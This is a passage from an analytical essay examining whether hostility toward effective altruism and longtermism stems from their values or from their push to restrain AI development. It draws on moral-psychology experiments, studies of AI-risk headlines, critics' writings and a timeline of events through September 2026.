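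In another experiment, 292 participants were less harsh in judging a partner who would push if that partner had found the decision very difficult (*d* = 0.55 for moral character), though they didn't send significantly more money. Bankman-Fried expressed no such difficulty when he accepted Tyler Cowen's bet on Earth's existence.

### Do people just trust those who agree with them?

FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a successful one by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, under *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. But the suspicion of people who would sacrifice a stranger may be unfair. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are* reports results from a trust game with real money. Others expected people who refused to sacrifice the stranger (the "deontological" judgment) to be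 more trustworthy than those who would sacrifice him, but they weren't.

Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) later obtained a very different result in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*. They described a military hospital where gas is leaking into a room of patients, and a doctor can divert it to a room with a single soldier in it. Each participant met eight partners, four who would divert the gas and four who wouldn't, and also said what they would do themselves.

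Participants who would divert the gas trusted utilitarian partners, who would also divert it, about 1.2 points more than the other partners on a five-point scale. Participants who wouldn't divert it trusted utilitarian partners about 0.8 points less than the others. The number of patients and whether the gas was deadly made much less difference. Since most participants would divert the gas, utilitarian partners were trusted more on average.

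The sample shrank from 1,400 to 930, mostly because 425 people failed a comprehension question that the researchers later thought might have been confusing. The main result holds with or without them. A more serious limit is that everyone read versions of one dilemma, in which most people happened to favor the utilitarian choice, although the researchers' pilot found the same pattern with the footbridge dilemma. Everett and his colleagues looked for this effect in 2016 and mostly didn't find it, because participants who would push someone off the footbridge usually showed no preference for others who would.

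The average distrust of people who would push in the footbridge dilemma is well established, but its cause is still in dispute. If Bostyn and colleagues are right, utilitarians attract other utilitarians and repel everyone else, so the average depends on who takes part in the study. That would fit effective altruism's popularity among its own recruits and its coldness in the eyes of outsiders.

### Bednets or the grandson's car

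*The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) separates two parts of utilitarianism. "Instrumental harm" means accepting harm to some people for the greater good, and "impartial beneficence" means giving everyone's welfare equal weight. Effective altruists rarely propose instrumental harm such as pushing someone off a bridge to save others, but they do ask people to help strangers with money that could go to someone close.

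In one dilemma, a grandmother has won $2,000 and can either give it to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity GiveWell recommends, to buy mosquito nets or give it to her grandson to fix his car. In the first experiment, 81% of those who read the dilemma thought the grandson should get the money.

In a later experiment, 485 Americans read about either a similar choice between charity and a grandson or a researcher who could sacrifice someone to identify a life-saving vaccine. The table shows the penalty, in standard deviations, for making the utilitarian choice.

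| Rated as | Sacrificing one to save many | Charity over the grandson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral | 1.49 | 0.04 (none) |
| Loyal | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| Competent | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| A good friend | 1.35 | 0.39 |
| A good spouse | 1.35 | 0.61 |
| A good boss | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| A good president | 0.49 | 0.00 (none) |

People thought the woman who chose the charity was less loyal than one who chose her grandson, but no less moral and no worse as a possible president. In two earlier experiments, people rated her higher as a possible president (*d* = 0.42 and 0.26). Voters may like a leader who is impartial, even if they want their own relatives to favor them.

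A much larger experiment during the pandemic had similar results. For *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), Everett, Colombatto, Awad and colleagues asked 23,929 people in 22 countries about leaders facing dilemmas over COVID-19. As Clara Colombatto explained in *Pandemic choices* (2021), people generally trusted leaders who endorsed impartial beneficence and distrusted those who accepted instrumental harm, even after the researchers allowed for whether participants agreed with the policy.

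These results suggest that some of the critics' accusations are much more damaging than others. The phrase "shrimp over families", from the memo that circulated in the White House, is a charge of disloyalty. In the experiments, putting strangers before family made someone seem a worse spouse but not a worse president. Hendrycks and Torres accuse utilitarians of being willing to risk or sacrifice people for a better future, which is much closer to instrumental harm and should do more damage if the public believes it. This is an extrapolation, though. The strangers in these dilemmas were human, and participants might have judged a grandmother who gave her $2,000 to shrimp much more harshly.

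### Looking heartless

*Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) compared how people judge two kinds of charitable donors. "Empathizers" feel for the people they help, while "deliberators" think about which charity achieves the most for the money. Across seven studies, people saw deliberators as less moral and less desirable as social partners. People also correctly expected deliberators to be judged this way, which may be one reason they don't compare charities before giving.

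This result is the clearest evidence that people distrust those who calculate, since both types of donor want to help. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* offers an explanation. Many people treat human life as sacred and don't want to trade one life against another, so they see someone who lets two people die to save three others as cold or even unfair. An effective altruist has to make such choices openly, because choosing the best charity means not choosing the others.

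People who seemed less moral than an empathizer could still seem decent. In the experiment with 485 Americans, participants rated the woman who chose the charity over her grandson 5.3 out of 7 for morality. They gave even the researcher who would sacrifice someone for the vaccine a 4.2, slightly above the middle of the scale.

### The name

The trolley, extinction and grandson texts never mention "effective altruism" or "longtermism", so they can't show whether people dislike the words. To test that, a researcher could give two random groups the same description but call the idea "longtermism" for one group and "protecting future generations" for the other. Any difference in their ratings would then come from the name. A poll in which everyone reads the same name and description can't separate reactions to the name from reactions to the idea.

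Reactions to the name are also the most likely to have changed since these experiments. In 2023, someone unfamiliar with effective altruism would have seen its name as two pleasant words. An older test of the name would provide little evidence of how a Republican reacts to it after the attacks of September 2026.

### Headlines about AI catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the AI ethicists' claim about distraction. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, about its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could cause and, in the later experiments,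 how likely and serious the effects would be.

The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably lower concern about present harms:

- In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe became slightly *more* convinced that AI could cause immediate harms (by 0.18 on a five-point scale). In the third experiment this effect was weaker and could have been chance.
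- In the second experiment, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is the best evidence of distraction, and it fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.
- In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

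Participants in every group of that last experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the debate shouldn't be "either-or".

This is strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. The critics' claim, though, is partly about institutions with limited time and money. A person can worry about two things at once, but a Senate committee can't spend the same afternoon on both extinction and face recognition, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to both. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions minutes after people read some headlines, so their results can't show whether years of such headlines changed what legislators,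 editors and donors did.

### From a short text to a campaign

Participants in these experiments were in a very different position from the people who attacked effective altruism in September 2026. A participant earns about a dollar for reading a paragraph about a stranger and has no reason to think about it again. In the gas-leak experiment, the bonus for playing well was at most 20 cents. An investor who thinks a safety law will cost him a fortune has good reason to keep thinking about the people behind it, regardless of his opinion of their views on trolley problems.

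Experimenters, like pollsters, also report averages that can hide a few very hostile people. Torres, Crary and Hendrycks each object to the values and have studied them for much longer than participants in an experiment do. A sample of online workers cannot show how many such critics there are, or how far others will follow them.

A vignette also presents an idea once, in neutral language, with the facts fixed. In the footbridge case, the stranger's body is certain to stop the trolley. Outside the laboratory, nobody can guarantee that a sacrifice will work, and opponents choose which example the public hears. Party loyalty affects people's reactions too. A Republican who hears Trump's officials condemn effective altruists may be reacting to who is speaking rather than to anything about foreigners or shrimp.

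Several of the researchers were also close to the ideas they tested. One co-author of the population experiments worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and David Moss of Rethink Priorities co-authored the study on calculating donors. There is little reason to suspect bias in the results, because that study is unflattering to effective altruists and the extinction researchers published their data. But the researchers' closeness to these ideas may have affected which questions they asked. They tested a future without war or sadness, but not one in which digital minds hold nearly all the resources and humans keep 0.01%.

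## Comparing cases to see whether hostility follows the values

Critics outside the laboratory choose their own targets, and their choices are evidence of what bothers them. If they attack effective altruists for their values, they should also attack other people who share those values and spare people who don't. Some of the movement's fiercest opponents hope for a future much like the one longtermists describe, and some of the most famous people who warn about AI come from outside the movement. The timing of the attacks is also evidence, because longtermists have published much the same philosophy since 2021 while hostility to them has risen and fallen.

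### Andreessen's 50 billion people

A longtermist could agree with most of what Marc Andreessen (2023) writes about humanity's growth in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, calls our planet "dramatically underpopulated". He thinks the population could easily reach 50 billion, and go far beyond that once people settle other planets. He wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. He writes that technology's ultimate mission is to advance life "both on Earth and in the stars".

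Yet Andreessen puts "existential risk" first in a list of names for what he calls a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and life. He also writes that slowing AI will cost lives, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He never names effective altruism or longtermism.

His list also includes sustainability, tech ethics, trust and safety, the precautionary principle and risk management. People who work in these fields don't share a view of the far future. A corporate sustainability officer, Timnit Gebru and Nick Bostrom would agree on little except that companies sometimes need restraining. Torres puts AI safety researchers in the same movement as Andreessen, who puts them in the same campaign as AI ethicists.

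But Andreessen shares less with longtermists than his talk of the stars suggests. His figure of fifty billion people is about six times the present population, while Bostrom's calculation for biological humans gives 10²³ alive at a time. Andreessen wants more people largely because they would bring more ideas and technology, and he doesn't argue that people who might never exist have a claim on us. He also says he rejects utopias, and he trusts markets over experts "playing God with everyone else's lives". His case shows that someone can hope for a huge human future in space and still attack others who hope for the same, but he disagrees with longtermists about values as well as about the danger. Regulation could also cost his firm a lot of money, though he may sincerely believe what he says.

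### Goertzel and Torres make the same accusation

Ben Goertzel, who wrote the cosmist manifesto, is a better test because he is more open than most longtermists about wanting a posthuman future. In Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he talks about the early Extropian community and his early AGI research with Yudkowsky, and argues for building AGI faster and without central control. The Trajectory's *Ben Goertzel*, an interview in the "Worthy Successor" series, describes his "cosmic orientation toward intelligence".

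A week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that the public had misunderstood him. Most reports described a programmer who had taken fright at his own work. Goertzel describes a committed effective altruist who joined the AI companies to change them from inside, then resigned when it would attract most attention. He offers three pieces of evidence:

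- In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change how politics works. It had reportedly received money from two of the movement's funds.
- In 2022 he received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, according to a research group's reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point".
- 80,000 Hours had for years advised ambitious young people to take jobs at AI companies.

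If this is right, Coxon moved in effective altruist circles before he worked on language models, and journalists should have said so. But a scholarship awarded four years before he resigned doesn't show that anyone planned his resignation. He also left two months before his shares in the company vested, which cost him money. Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fear was sincere.

Goertzel also objects to the movement's values. He calls its beliefs "unpleasantly weird" and, though he wants the cosmic future himself, complains that longtermists let trillions of future minds outweigh the eight billion people alive now. He thinks Bankman-Fried used this reasoning as an excuse, but says it would be unfair to blame all effective altruists for the fraud. A slowdown would also hinder Goertzel's own work, since he founded SingularityNET, which works on decentralised AI.

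Goertzel's accusation of coordination has little to do with any of this, since Torres makes it too. In *AI Safety, Explained*, published eight days after Goertzel's essay, Torres (2026) attributes the publicity for Coxon to an apparent "coordinated effort" among "TESCREAL folks". The C in that acronym stands for cosmism, Goertzel's own philosophy. The two critics disagree completely about whether posthumans should inherit the universe, so their shared suspicion needs another explanation. The obvious explanation is that both distrust the movement's money and its skill at getting attention.

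A few critics do behave as the values theory predicts. Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, places rationalists on both sides of the argument about speeding up AI, and describes all of them as a movement awaiting "a Machine God". Like Torres, he objects to the belief itself, whatever policy people draw from it. He wrongly says effective altruists want money spent on guarding against asteroids and rogue AI instead of on saving poor people's lives, but his hostility follows what he thinks their values are. David Sacks and Andreessen, by contrast, oppose only the people who want AI restrained.

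### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of the same danger as many effective altruists but give different reasons. *AI Godfather* (2026), a post on the link site Drudge Retort, quotes Hinton telling the Guardian that we are creating alien beings and that he is "willing to be selfish and choose humans". A total utilitarian has no reason to prefer humans as such, so Hinton sides with Hendrycks in that argument.

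In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) describes how he changed his mind. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning and says he couldn't keep it up after ChatGPT came out. He writes that AI threatens "our societies and the fabric of human experience itself" and that leading models are causing new harms week after week, concerns that people can share without accepting longtermism.

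If critics objected only to longtermist values, they would leave Bengio and Hinton alone, but they haven't entirely done so. Gebru put Bengio outside the TESCREAL bundle but still questioned his motives, and Häggström accuses her and Torres of quoting Hinton unfairly. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, goes further and calls everyone in AI safety outside the rationalist core "a smokescreen" for it. Outsiders can't answer that charge by showing that they are independent, because their independence is what would make them useful as a smokescreen.

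Trump's allies aimed their September slogan and memo at effective altruism and Dario Amodei. Trump's own claim that the danger is a hoax applies equally to Hinton, who has since given Trump a personal reason to hit back. *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports an interview in which Hinton also criticised Trump's understanding of AI.

These examples don't settle whether Hinton and Bengio get the same treatment as effective altruists. A researcher could test this by taking equal numbers of articles about the two scientists and about leading effective altruists, and counting how many attack the person's motives, associates or beliefs. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret. Both men have won the Turing Award and Hinton has a Nobel Prize, so calling them cranks is risky, and neither runs a company that has quarrelled with the Pentagon.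 Bengio also isn't entirely separate from effective altruism, because LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, got some of its initial funding from Open Philanthropy.

Calling a body scientific offers it less protection against questions about money. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that a supposedly independent United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. Those ties are a reason for concern whatever the panel's members think about future generations.

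### From August 2022 to September 2026

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022, before the FTX scandal and before anyone had proposed a serious law against building powerful AI. It was the most widely publicised statement of longtermist values up to then. TIME put MacAskill on its cover, and Gideon Lewis-Kraus wrote a long and mostly sympathetic profile for the New Yorker, though he worried about what sudden wealth was doing to the movement. Objections to the values came mostly in reviews and columns. The philosopher Kieran Setiya disputed the book's population ethics in the Boston Review, and Christine Emba argued in the Washington Post that longtermism wasn't ethically sound.

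FTX collapsed three months later. In March 2023 TIME, which had celebrated the movement in August, published an investigation of the warnings its leaders had received about Bankman-Fried. MacAskill's philosophy hadn't changed in those seven months, so the fraud is the best explanation for the magazine's change of tone. But the contrast probably exaggerates the fraud's effect, because publicists were promoting the book in August and coverage would have cooled somewhat anyway. The scandal may also have led editors to take old objections to the philosophy more seriously, in which case some of the later hostility was about values even though the fraud prompted it.

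The later peaks can be compared with what had just happened.

| Date | Event | New statement of values? | New threat to AI development? | Reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 | *What We Owe the Future* | Yes | No | Mostly friendly press, some critical reviews |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses | No | No | Hostile coverage of the movement and its leaders |
| March 2023 | Open letter calls for a pause | No | Yes | AI ethicists object within days |
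| November 2023 | OpenAI's board fires Altman | No | Yes | Investors blame effective altruism |
| 2024 | California debates SB 1047 | No | Yes | Investors and founders attack the bill's backers |
| August 2025 | "Better Futures" | Yes | No | Discussion inside the movement |
| November 2025 | White House tries to override state AI laws | No | Yes, from the states | Sacks attacks the movement's donors |
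| September 2026 | Coxon resigns and executives ask for a slowdown | No | Yes | Trump's officials attack the movement by name |

Neither statement of values set off a political campaign, but most of the threats to AI development were followed by attacks from people who wanted it to continue. The ethicists who responded to the pause letter are an exception, because they also wanted AI companies restrained but objected to the letter's priorities. The comparison is also weak statistical evidence because it covers only eight events, chosen after the fact.

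Better data exist for September 2026. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorts more than 10,000 tweets, from dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI, into nine lines of attack. All nine spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation on 8 September. They included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. The liability argument has nothing to do with anyone's values, so its spike alongside the others suggests that these critics were reacting to the prospect of regulation.

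Many of the most active accounts belonged to the White House, the *All-In* podcast, Andreessen's firm or political groups tied to the industry. But Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think the fear of AI is industry hype.

He chose the accounts because they were promoting these attacks, so his count can't show how common such opinions were among other users. He also doesn't compare the attacks with friendly tweets. People had viewed Coxon's thread 173 million times by late September, so praise for AI safety must have increased as well. The reception of *What We Owe the Future* is a useful comparison because the movement had plenty of attention in August 2022 without threatening anybody's business, and no campaign followed.

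Even a complete record of dates would show only what prompted the critics to write. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan 2026) accuses the rationalist community of race science and an affection for autocracy, and says this history matters now because the community's alumni are asking the public to trust them on AI. Anthropic's approaching share sale prompted Torres's September essay, but Torres, Crary, and Cremer and Kemp had all published attacks in 2021, before the fraud and before any major AI bill. So some hostility to the values existed before there was a scandal or a threat, though far fewer people heard about it.

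### Why Rao stopped ignoring them

Venkatesh Rao's essay *EA Safety* (2026) allows a comparison within one person over time. Rao, a blogger, has known members of the rationalist community since about 2006, when he and they were starting out, and counts many of them as friends. He has never accepted their foundational ideas, but for most of that time he thought them harmless and only teased them mildly. He now thinks they have become "too big and consequential to safely ignore", so the essay sets out his objections.

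Rao uses "EA formation" to mean effective altruism together with rationalism, longtermism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. He says its stated aims are generally not malign, but he objects that its members combine very abstract moral reasoning with a strong urge to act on it. They readily change a probability from 80% to 60%, he argues, but rarely doubt the framework that produced the number. For instance, a forecaster may revise the chance of catastrophe every month without asking whether the value of different futures can be added up at all, or who gave forecasters the right to set everyone's priorities. Rao wants other institutions to check and balance the formation's power.

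Rao says he has disagreed with these people for nearly 20 years and that only their influence has changed. That is good evidence that power can turn a private disagreement into a public attack. The disagreement is still relevant, since Rao might have stayed silent if an equally powerful group had held ideas he accepted. His essay is also his own explanation of his motives, and it appeared nine days after Coxon's resignation, when many people were arguing about the subject.

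His argument about doubt doesn't depend on the movement's size, and effective altruists could answer it by giving more weight to moral traditions that reject their arithmetic. That wouldn't answer his worry about power, because he would still want to restrain a movement that became humbler about ethics but kept its money and its friends in AI companies.

### "Better Futures" and the retreat from a word

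If values alone provoked hostility, MacAskill's "Better Futures" essays should have provoked more of it than ordinary AI safety does. Inside the movement, their general direction was popular. MacAskill drew on the essays two months later in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a post that scored 477 in the forum's voting. He urged effective altruists to add subjects such as AI welfare, AI character and AI persuasion to their work on safety, arguing that technical safety already had a strong supply of recruits and starting salaries of around $1 million at some employers, while hardly anyone was training for the other subjects.

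Votes on a movement's own forum are weak evidence of what outsiders think. The clearest outside attacks on these ideas came from Hendrycks and Williams, who also fear AI, and their criticism is some of the best evidence that the values themselves provoke hostility. Trump's political adviser also mocked civil rights for digital minds, but only as one item in a memo about Amodei. Sacks and the other investors have concentrated their criticism on safety rules. They may not have heard of "Better Futures", or may have ignored it because nobody has yet proposed a law based on it, so their silence doesn't show that they would tolerate its aims.

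Longtermists have not retreated from those aims. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports that many have shifted their focus from preventing extinction to dangers that people would survive, above all the concentration of extreme power in a few hands. She gives three reasons. Alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago. AI is improving slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but perhaps too fast for governments to respond. And American government is in worse shape than she had expected by now.

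None of these reasons is fear of critics, but Hutchinson suspects that wider appeal played some part. A seizure of power seems plausible to more people than extinction does, and a growing coalition has an incentive to emphasise what its members agree on. One commenter thought this could explain the whole shift. If so, longtermists adjusted to public opinion by stressing a different danger, but kept their interest in how good the future will be.

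MacAskill replied with a survey he had run in February at the Existential Security Summit. Sixteen people ranked nine problems by priority. They put AI-enabled concentration of power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. The ideas that outsiders find strangest made the list but ranked near the bottom, with AI wellbeing and rights seventh and the governance of space last. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. Without an earlier survey, nobody can tell whether those ideas had fallen in priority. He also estimated that, after allowing for quality, AI safety still receives between ten and a hundred times as much money and labour as work on concentrated power.

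In the same reply, MacAskill made little effort to sound less alarming to people like Hendrycks. He saw an under 1% chance that some event by 2100 will stop life from Earth from ever reaching the stars, because AI systems would go there even if they had taken power from humans. For him, AI safety is therefore about "who we want to guide the future". He puts the chance that humans would survive such a takeover at perhaps 80%. Someone hiding controversial values from critics would be unlikely to write this on a public forum.

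Effective altruists may also have temporarily retreated from discussing positive futures earlier. Another commenter, Tobias Häberli, agreed that the recent shift had happened but remembered more discussion of positive futures a decade ago than two or three years ago, when effective altruists were unusually focused on extinction. FTX's collapse shortly before that period may have made people cautious, but ChatGPT's release in the same month as the collapse had also made the danger feel closer. Hutchinson hadn't noticed the earlier change, and both were relying on memory.

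Use of the word "longtermist" has fallen more than support for the aims it describes. A commenter who still calls himself a longtermist rarely meets others who do, though Hutchinson's experience is different. Jordan Arel suggested that people who work mainly on preventing extinction dropped the label because they saw it as a liability, while those who work on the quality of the future kept it. If he is right, part of the shift Hutchinson noticed is a change of label, and some of the people she thinks have moved on are still working to prevent extinction.
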